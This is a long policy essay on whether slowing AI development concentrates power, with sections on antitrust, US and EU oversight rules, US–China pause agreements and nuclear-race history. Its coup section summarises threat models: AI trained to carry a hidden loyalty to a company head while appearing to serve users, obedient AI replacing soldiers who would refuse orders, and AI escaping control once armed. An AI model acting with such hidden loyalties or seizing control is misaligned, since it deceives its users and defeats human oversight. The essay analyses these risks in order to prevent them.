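Sharing safety research could reduce the danger without changing who leads. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder with AI because some methods that make a model do what its developer intends also make it more useful. The United States would therefore sometimes have to choose between making Chinese AI safer and keeping it behind.

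## Does slowing down spread power or concentrate it?

The Chinese Communist Party might misuse AGI if it got there first, but an American president or the head of a company could also use it to seize power. A delay can make that harder by leaving several developers with similar models, or easier by putting a few people in charge of every developer's models.

### Seizing power without many helpers

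AI could remove the need for human helpers in a coup, just as it could in surveillance and repression. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that it could do the jobs of the soldiers and officials whose refusal would normally make a coup fail, so a handful of people, or even one, could seize a country. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him. A human army may refuse to fire on protesters, but obedient machines wouldn't.
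- **Secret loyalty.** The head of a company has its AI train the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve its users. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until the armed forces are running systems that answer to him.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several institutions.

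A company's staff are another check, because they can refuse an order or tell the press about it. But the fewer people a company needs to build its next model, the fewer there are to object. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

### When rivals catch up

Trailing developers catch up mainly when the leader pauses alone, or when some developers agree to slow down together and others don't join. Once several developers have equally good AI, none of them has exclusive access to that level of capability. They can also test each other's released models for secret loyalties and build defences.

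However, having more developers also means more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each developer's leaders have the same small chance of trying. An attempt is then about four times as likely with four developers as with one, so competition makes a takeover less likely only if each attempt is less than about a quarter as likely to succeed as a lone developer's would be. That seems plausible while the rivals can stop one another, but less so if AI makes attacking much easier than defending.

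A pause can let rivals catch up, and whether that is good depends on who was ahead. Having equal rivals is a protection if the leader was the developer most likely to abuse its power. But if the leader was trustworthy and its nearest rival answers to a dictator, the pause has helped the dictator.

Slowing down also makes a small lead less likely to grow into dominance, whether or not the leader is trustworthy. If AI only doubles the pace of research, a six-month lead is worth just one year of ordinary progress. Joint pacing or a global halt could prevent a bigger jump, as could Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait if every leading company had to observe it. A pause that ends before AI has greatly accelerated research does much less.

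Someone who trusts the leader may not want that restraint. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers a world in which a failure of global cooperation could destroy humanity, for example because a doomsday device has become cheap to build. It suggests that letting one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage might help, as might better cooperation. That actor could then stabilise the world by taking control of the dangerous technology or watching for anyone about to misuse it. But an actor strong enough to do this could also do many other things, and nobody could stop it.

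A delay spreads power only if the leader slows its own research. If a company merely stops releasing its best models and keeps using them itself, its exclusive access grows. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI had told Axios that employees were asking whether the companies could safely release some of their internal models at all. Keeping such a model private may prevent criminals from misusing it, but it leaves the company's leaders with an ability nobody else has.

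A surgical pause has the same drawback, because it comes when the leader has, or nearly has, AI that no rival can match. *Contra Scott on SURA* traces such plans to a "small-coalition" mentality among people working on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. The public has to trust that coalition while the pause lasts. An earlier pause avoids this because the leader's models are still too weak to help it seize power, although researchers may learn less from them.

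### When someone has to enforce the limit

Licences and joint limits tend to protect the companies that lead when the rules begin. A start-up may not be able to afford the tests and lawyers that a licence requires, and if all developers slow down in proportion, their order stays the same. But a fixed ceiling on capability has the opposite effect, because followers can catch up while the leaders wait. A limit on how much better each model may be than the last favours the leaders more than a fixed ceiling does.

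A compute cap or a verified global halt also needs a body that knows where the chips are and can decide who uses them. Anyone who took control of that body could stop every project except their own. Even a slow secret project might then gain a decisive advantage, because all the others would be stopped. This danger depends less on which company leads than on who governs the countries that enforce the halt. A unilateral pause doesn't create this danger, because a company can stop its own work without an outside body to enforce the pause.

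One precaution is to separate inspection from control. Inspectors who can count chips and publish the results, but can't run anything on them, are much less worth capturing than an agency that controls the data centres. Having inspectors from rival countries at the same site would make it even harder to grant a secret exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent paid subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

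According to the suit, most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", Huamani writes, but not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask the government for rules or an exemption.

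Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the suit is weak evidence of collusion. But it raises a problem for anyone who wants to slow AI down without changing who leads. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, the leading company can't legally arrange for its rivals to pause with it, so it could only pause alone and lose its lead.

Amodei had anticipated this and used his essay to ask the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's "moat-digging" charge was that the companies were trying to keep out competitors.

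Others were just as suspicious. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

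A narrow antitrust waiver that let companies talk about tests and incidents would spread knowledge. A broad one that let them agree on how fast to develop would concentrate power, because the leaders could decide together how much competition they face, and outsiders would struggle to tell a safe speed from a profitable one.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the Supreme Court may already have ruled out trading competition for safety in a 1978 case, when it rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public.

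Companies could still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge a particular plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes like this leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Liability is another option, and it needs no agreement between companies. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's point that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm they cause.

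A government-imposed slowdown avoids most of the antitrust problem. But it gives officials more power over AI and creates a danger that someone will capture the enforcer.

### One project or several?

A government could also replace the competing companies with a single national project. Most race models suggest that fewer racers would be safer, but a single project would also have fewer checks on its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Hadshar and Davidson, weighs the main effects:

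| Issue | In favour of one project | In favour of several |
|---|---|---|
| Racing in the West | It has no Western competitor to beat | Regulation can slow companies down too, and competition rewards some safety work |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the lead and leave more time to pause | China might pool its compute as well, or blockade Taiwan |
| Theft of models | There are fewer systems to protect, with more government help | Spies would have more reason to attack one big project, and might start earlier |
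| Power | The law could limit what the project may do | Rivals have the skill and motive to expose abuse |

The note finds it very unclear whether a single project or several would be better, but its tentative guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate so much power. Competing companies have to sell good AI to the public, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. A single project would also be closer to the White House, since a president can give more attention to one project than to each of several.

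A well-designed project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But a government could drop these checks. The note also raises the concern that a project could ignore them once it had "huge amounts of power".

Forethought also doubts that a single project would make a pause more likely. Pooling compute might give the United States a longer lead, but a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial time.

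Parts of the note's argument look weaker to someone who wants a delay. The note lists bureaucracy and lost innovation as reasons a single project might be slower, and treats this mainly as a threat to the American lead. If AGI is arriving too fast, being slower is also an advantage. The note calls it "pretty feasible" to regulate the race between Western companies. President Trump's resistance to a slowdown makes that less convincing, but he would control a national project too, so his resistance counts against both options.

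The trade-off fits into a small extension of the break-even model. Suppose a developer loses control of its AI with probability *r*. If it keeps control, the people in charge seize power with probability *h*. A good outcome is worth 1, loss of control is worth 0, and a takeover by people is worth *w*. The expected value is

(1 − *r*)·(1 − *h* + *h*·*w*)

Suppose that with several competing developers, *r* is 30% and *h* is 5%. A single project is better only if its own chance of a takeover stays below these limits:

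| Value of a takeover by people (*w*) | Limit if one project cuts *r* to 20% | Limit if it cuts *r* to 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 10% |
| 0 | 17% | 8% |
| −0.5 | 13% | 7% |

If ending the domestic race makes AI much safer, a single project can be the better choice even if it is more than twice as likely as competing projects to produce a dictator. If China speeds up in response and the risk hardly falls, which is closer to what Forethought expects, even a small increase in the chance of a takeover makes a single project the worse choice.

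### Is a takeover by people worse than losing control to AI?

The table's rows differ on how bad a human takeover would be, and there are serious arguments for each view. A human ruler would probably keep other people alive, while an AI with its own aims might have no use for them. Superintelligence could also make a ruler so rich that giving everyone a comfortable life would cost him almost nothing. He might mellow with age or hand power back.

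On the other hand, people who seize power are likely to be more ruthless than most, and some enjoy dominating others. A vengeful or fanatical ruler could keep people alive in misery, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. An AI that escapes control also might not be indifferent, because some of its training to be helpful and honest might survive.

The case for preferring a human ruler is weaker if AI could keep his regime in power permanently. Dictatorships usually end because the dictator dies, his allies turn on him or he loses a war, and AI could prevent all three. It could keep him alive far longer, or go on enforcing his wishes after his death. It could also detect plots early and replace the allies who might have betrayed him. Seizing one country wouldn't guarantee a permanent regime, because he would still have to fear foreign rivals unless he could dominate them too.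 If he did dominate them, there would be little hope of people one day overthrowing him.

An attempted coup can also lead to loss of control. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it weapons and authority, and to remove the people who might have stopped it. If the AI turns out to have aims of its own, it will already have much of what it needs to take control itself.

Safety work that makes AI more obedient also helps anyone who wants to use it for a coup. If *h* is 10%, cutting *r* from 50% to 20% raises the overall chance of a human takeover from 5% to 8%. The cut is still worthwhile as long as *w* is above −(1 − *h*)/*h*, which is −9 here. It would do harm only if a takeover were more than nine times as bad as a good outcome is good. If *h* were 50%, the limit would be −1, and someone who expects endless tyranny might put *w* below that. Fear of a dictator is therefore a reason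 to spend part of any delay on making AI refuse unlawful orders, but for most people it isn't a reason to leave AI uncontrollable.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could also give power to AI without anyone seizing it. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They think refusing to hand over control is irrational or even unethical once a machine is demonstrably safer than a person.

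Mills also collected remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he added that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

His rivals disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

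Amodei said it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Castro writes that Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. But The Straits Times noted that his answer didn't address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

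The argument is little help in judging which company would be the safest winner. Amodei and Altman both say that people should stay in control while selling products that take over more and more human work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", but his company has a commercial interest in the answer too.

Saying that humans should stay in control also doesn't specify which humans. Davidson and colleagues fear an AI that obeys only the head of one company, but such an AI is still under human control. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. This training should reduce the risk of loss of control, but it helps against a coup only if the overseers aren't the ones attempting it. An AI that refuses to help with a coup has to disobey whoever is attempting it, possibly its own developer.

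Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions over to AI. An army that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't, and a company whose researchers check each step may fall behind one that lets AI build the next model alone. A slowdown eases this pressure for those who take part only if they slow down together. A company that fell behind during a unilateral pause might feel even more pressure afterwards.

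The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then lose control even if no machine or dictator took it. A delay would postpone this loss, but would prevent it only if people used the time to learn how the systems work and decide who may overrule them.

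## Would governments use the extra time to build working oversight?

Deciding who may overrule AI, and the companies that build it, is mostly a job for governments. If they did it well, it would matter less which developer came first, because the same rules would restrain all of them. Oversight would have to do four things:

- See inside companies, since a developer can do dangerous work with a model it has never released.
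- Stop a dangerous project, including one that a company runs only in-house.
- Survive a change of government, or the next president could switch it off.
- Bind foreign rivals, or it would restrain only the side that adopted it.

In the first break-even example, a delay is worthwhile unless it shifts more than 12 percentage points of probability to B. Suppose the delay also has a 50% chance of producing oversight that raises the value of a good outcome under B from 0.6 to 0.9. The 12-point limit then rises to about 21 points, or to 40 if the oversight is certain. Someone who expects governments to use the time well has much less reason to worry about losing the lead.

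### What governments have built since 2023

At the start of 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law aimed at frontier models. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required safety reports, lasted less than 15 months. The strongest rules now come from the EU and American states.

| What oversight must do | Rules in force in December 2026 | Promises and proposals |
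|---|---|---|
| See inside companies | EU officials can demand documents and test models. California requires safety frameworks and incident reports | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Stop a dangerous project | The EU can order a model off its market. Washington can use export-control law, as it did against Anthropic in June | Amodei wants a federal power to block releases and internal training |
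| Survive a change of government | Repealing the EU and state laws takes a vote of lawmakers | The White House Accord depends on the goodwill of the president and the companies |
| Bind foreign rivals | EU law covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. American controls restrict chip exports | The United States and China have agreed to talk and to report incidents, but not to limit development |

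Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market. If an American company used an unreleased model to build its successor, the Commission would have little power to intervene.

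California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lightly regulates developers' in-house use of their models. The largest developers must send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in that use, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. But the state can't block a model, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

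There is no comparable federal law. In an order, President Trump asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, as summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Congress adopted it in that form, the country could have fewer binding rules than it has now.

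### The White House Accord

The main federal effort is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

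For two months, the accord had no deadlines. A White House task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the boards' reviews also have a January date.

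This is faster than most governments work, and it covers every leading American developer, including Meta and SpaceX, which have shown little interest in outside scrutiny. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Faisal (2026) also points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor who found something alarming in January could tell the company, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the project.

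### Amodei's plan and its sequel

Amodei's September plan aims at more than this. In its first step, every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sit among the staff of some banks. This step comes first because without the evaluators nobody could verify a promise to go slowly. In the second step, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. They need the government's help to do this. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

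He didn't want extra time in 2023 because that year's models couldn't deceive anyone or act for long by themselves, which in his view left researchers little to study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous would now greatly reduce the risk and let the public debate how to use the technology.

His November sequel turns the plan into an outline for a federal law with five principles. Lifland quotes most of the text, and Parekh (2026) summarises the rest in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

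| Principle | What a company at or near the frontier would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one in-house, and public disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Compulsory tests by the government or by organisations it licenses, with a government power to block releases, training and in-house use |
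| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a much stronger model may help improve later ones |
| Pacing | No training or use of models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security |

Such a law would let the government see what companies are doing and stop a project, and a new president couldn't repeal the law alone. It would not directly affect China, which Amodei wants to restrain with tighter export controls.

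Anthropic had already proposed part of this in June. Its framework included a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the company, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. To stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator, the framework would have someone rate the evaluators and assign them to companies. Under the White House's December deadlines, companies hire the evaluators themselves.

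### Would the rules work?

A government that can block a model also needs a way to decide when to do so. OpenAI published a proposal for federal oversight in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found it far more detailed about overriding state law than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. Most of what the system needs to work "has yet to be built", and policymakers would have to do much of that work.

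Amodei's fifth principle has the same weakness. Lifland wants the government to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work. But he expects disputes over which models are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is primitive and competent evaluators may disagree. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can verify the cap by counting chips and checking what they are running.

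Mowshowitz shares Amodei's wish to keep stricter state laws and liability, though he notes that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. For example, a company can't pay damages for a catastrophe that destroys it. His main complaint is still that Amodei assumes, without argument, that good management can make the risks very small. If that assumption is wrong, a government could enforce all five principles competently and still license a lethal AI system.

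The speed limit also looks too weak for its purpose. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might improve itself. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

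The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when a company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), his reasoning is that a company that doesn't trust a model with ordinary users certainly shouldn't trust it to build the next one. The rule would also limit the advantage a company's leaders get from keeping their best model to themselves. But it would give a company in a hurry a reason to release a model before its safeguards against criminals were ready.

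Some of these rules could backfire if only the United States used them. *Agreements Have a Clock* puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. If the leader makes its researchers use older models, much as Amodei's speed limit would, the chance rises to 87%. A ceiling on monthly risk, which resembles his pacing principle, raises it to 97%. Both rules make the leader's program safer, but they slow it most near the end, so the follower's less careful program can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute from the start and giving safety 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe to 41%.

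Those percentages come from a deliberately pessimistic scenario. They also assume that the first country to build AGI ends the danger from the other country's AI. Still, if China hasn't agreed to slow down, they are a reason to prefer an early cap on compute to a measure that slows development only later.

### Why China might refuse second place

If both countries stop and keep their word, the leader doesn't change, so *s* is zero in the break-even condition. A shared pause can also last longer. In the same scenario, a leader that pauses alone has to restart within 12 months to stay ahead, which leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, compared with 7% for a joint pause of 24 months. But if the follower completes its program after the leader has finished, the chance of catastrophe with the joint pause is 79%, so the deal would also have to settle what each side may do when the pause ends.

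A freeze favors the country that is ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's access to chips. The threat works only if the United States would ease the restrictions in return for China's agreement. Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while the United States keeps its export controls, so China would face the controls whether or not it agreed.

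*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough idea of how much second place matters. In its main example, each country would win half the control over the future in an open race, and keeps that share under the agreement. Both are then willing to pay for enough inspection to support a pause of almost 19 months. If the leader's share is 55%, the follower gains less from the deal and more from cheating, and the limit falls to 11 months. At 60%, it falls to three months. By the same formulas, no agreement is possible at about 62%. Threatening to throttle China's AI development may persuade it to negotiate, but throttling it too much could leave China with too little reason to comply.

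A fixed ceiling on capability, which lets followers catch up, would be fairer but much harder to police. If the two countries are equally advanced, either one takes the lead as soon as it cheats. Inspection can deter that only if a small lead is useless. In the paper's example, a deal between equals can't start if a six-month lead would be decisive, and it lasts about a year if a decisive lead takes twelve months.

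The United States and China have so far avoided these questions in their talks. In September, the two governments agreed to set up an incident hotline and a dialogue on advanced AI. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A hotline could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

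### How long could an agreement hold?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, is the most detailed proposal for a deal in which governments would use the extra time to build working oversight. Inspectors would count chips, audit data centres and make sure that training took place only in audited clusters, and both sides would make their research transparent. Lifland also mentions Plan S, the global halt proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Either plan works only as long as a country that catches the other cheating still has time to respond.

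*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates that time. It starts from a follower that makes progress partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. Suppose its own research advances at speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and copying closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. It catches up after

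(1/*δ*)·ln(1 + *δ*·*G*/*a*) months

A follower six months behind a paused leader needs six months to catch up if it does all its own research, and about 12 if 80% of its progress comes from copying. The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart after discovering that the follower has cheated.

During a pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but the window shrinks as both countries keep installing chips. The paper assumes their computing power doubles every six months.

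To see when a deal would fail, the paper gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if it does. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If there is less time to catch cheating, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Neither country will accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than 1.5, the difference between both pausing and both racing.

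| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes the limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspection extends the deal to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents the deal from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, the deal lasts only 11 months. Both countries could extend the deal by doing the same safety research and letting inspectors verify it. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable, adding about six and a half months in the paper's illustration.

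The payoffs are invented, so nobody should plan around month 18.9. A 32% chance of discovery also means a determined cheat would succeed about two times in three, and a government that feared a permanent dictatorship would want a much higher chance of discovery. The more reliable result is that inspection has to improve every year just to provide the same protection, and Plan A's pause lasts five years.

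In this model, the time a secret program would need shrinks only because the number of chips grows. If the agreement also froze each country's stock of chips, a secret program would need as long in the fourth year as in the first. A freeze would be expensive, since the same chips serve ordinary customers. It would also require knowing where the existing chips are, and smugglers have already moved many of them into China.

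If the race is very dangerous, there is a different problem: countries can't credibly threaten to restart it. The threat is believable at the milder risks in the game. But with the 80% chance of catastrophe in the paper's own scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay stopped than join a race that would probably kill everyone, and the rival would know it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. At the standard cost of inspection, the agreement then holds from month 6 to month 10. Before that, the governments would need some other reason to trust each other, at a time when they probably trust each other least.

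### Could delay make oversight worse?

All of this assumes that oversight improves with time, which it may not. Biden's reporting rules are gone, and the accord could disappear too. Political turnover can also help. Control in Washington is about to shift after November's midterm elections, which Parekh calls a blue wave, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports growing calls for new restrictions. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2028, a delay of more than a year would leave it to the next president. People who distrust the Trump administration may welcome that, but they don't know who will replace it.

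Lobbying is a more predictable problem, because delay gives companies more time for it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. Much of the industry campaigned against it, the governor vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later had neither requirement. New York's legislature passed a bill that barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Karpf believes that every new technology "bends toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives, and he notes that Anthropic puts its potential market at $30 trillion. Regulators' budgets are unlikely to grow as fast as the companies' budgets.

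Even a small decline would matter in the first break-even example, because A is the likely winner. If weaker oversight reduced the value of a good outcome under A from 1 to 0.95, the limit would fall from 12 points to less than 3. At 0.93, the delay would be a mistake even if it didn't change the leader.

So far, though, lobbying has weakened laws more than it has prevented them. California and New York had no rules for frontier models in 2023, but both have since passed some. Legislatures are slow. In June, Anthropic's chief executive compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If AI is moving too fast for them, slowing it down is one of the few ways to let them catch up.

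The end of a pause may be the most dangerous moment, because the chips that have piled up could cause the sudden jump that Bostrom warns about. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same 18-month period as Gan's study of pauses, which ends when AI outdoes top experts. The paper's equations imply the following for a pause at the start of that period:

| Length of the pause | Months from the restart to the end of the period | Total delay |
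|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | None |
| 1 year | 11.2 | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 43 months |

A one-year pause therefore delays the end of the transition by only five months, and after a five-year pause, regulators would have about a month to watch the whole transition. In practice, other bottlenecks would probably slow research, and years of safety work would make each step less dangerous. But a government that planned to learn from each new generation of models would have very little time to do so. Letting companies use the extra chips only gradually would avoid the jump, but it would require enforcing a limit when breaking it could give a country its largest lead within a few weeks.

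## What do nuclear and biological weapons races show about losing a lead?

In four well-documented cases involving nuclear or biological weapons, governments had to choose between racing to develop them and holding back while a rival might continue. In three of these cases, the leading side badly misjudged what its rival was doing.

| Case | Lead | What the leader believed | What the leader did | What the rival was doing | Controls |
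|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939–1945 | The Allies, by years | Germany might get the bomb first | Raced, and went on after the fear had gone | Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942 | None |
| American monopoly, 1945–1949 | The US, by four years | Moscow probably needed at least five years | Built a few bombs and proposed international control | Building a bomb as fast as it could | UN talks failed in 1946 |
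| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955 | The US, by 20 months to three years | Moscow could build one too | Raced | Working on its own by 1949 | None before the first tests |
| Biological weapons, 1969–1992 | The US, probably | Moscow had a program of unknown size | Gave up its weapons | Signed a ban and secretly expanded | A treaty without inspections |

### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe feared that Hitler would get the first atomic bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, began lobbying the US government for an American project in 1939. Two years later, the same fear led President Roosevelt to make the bomb a top priority. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, called it "false fear" in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Germany had an atomic project, but its army concluded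 in 1942 that the project couldn't produce a bomb in time for the war. The Allies became sure of this only near the end of 1944.

Roosevelt could hardly have known in 1941 that Germany would not build an atomic bomb, and a Nazi bomb would have been terrible enough to justify a race even if it was unlikely. By the end of 1944 that reason no longer applied, but the United States kept working on its own bomb.

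Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project to prevent a Nazi victory and resigned when he learned that the Germans had dropped their own project long before. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article about leaving, describes his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat stayed for some months after that because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

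Hardly anyone followed him. Some colleagues told him they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He had no chance to change their minds, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. Mowshowitz argues that a resignation can warn the public, but this requires that the person who resigns be free to talk.

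Anyone who justifies an AI race by pointing to a rival could decide in advance what news about that rival would make them stop. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, and by the time Germany was out of the race, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, already saw the Soviet Union as a rival.

### How long did Americans think they had?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own four years and six weeks later. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collected American guesses about how long the monopoly would last:

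| Who | Date of the guess | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in secret |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, and perhaps after 1970 |
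| CIA | 1948 | Most likely mid-1953, and mid-1950 at the earliest |

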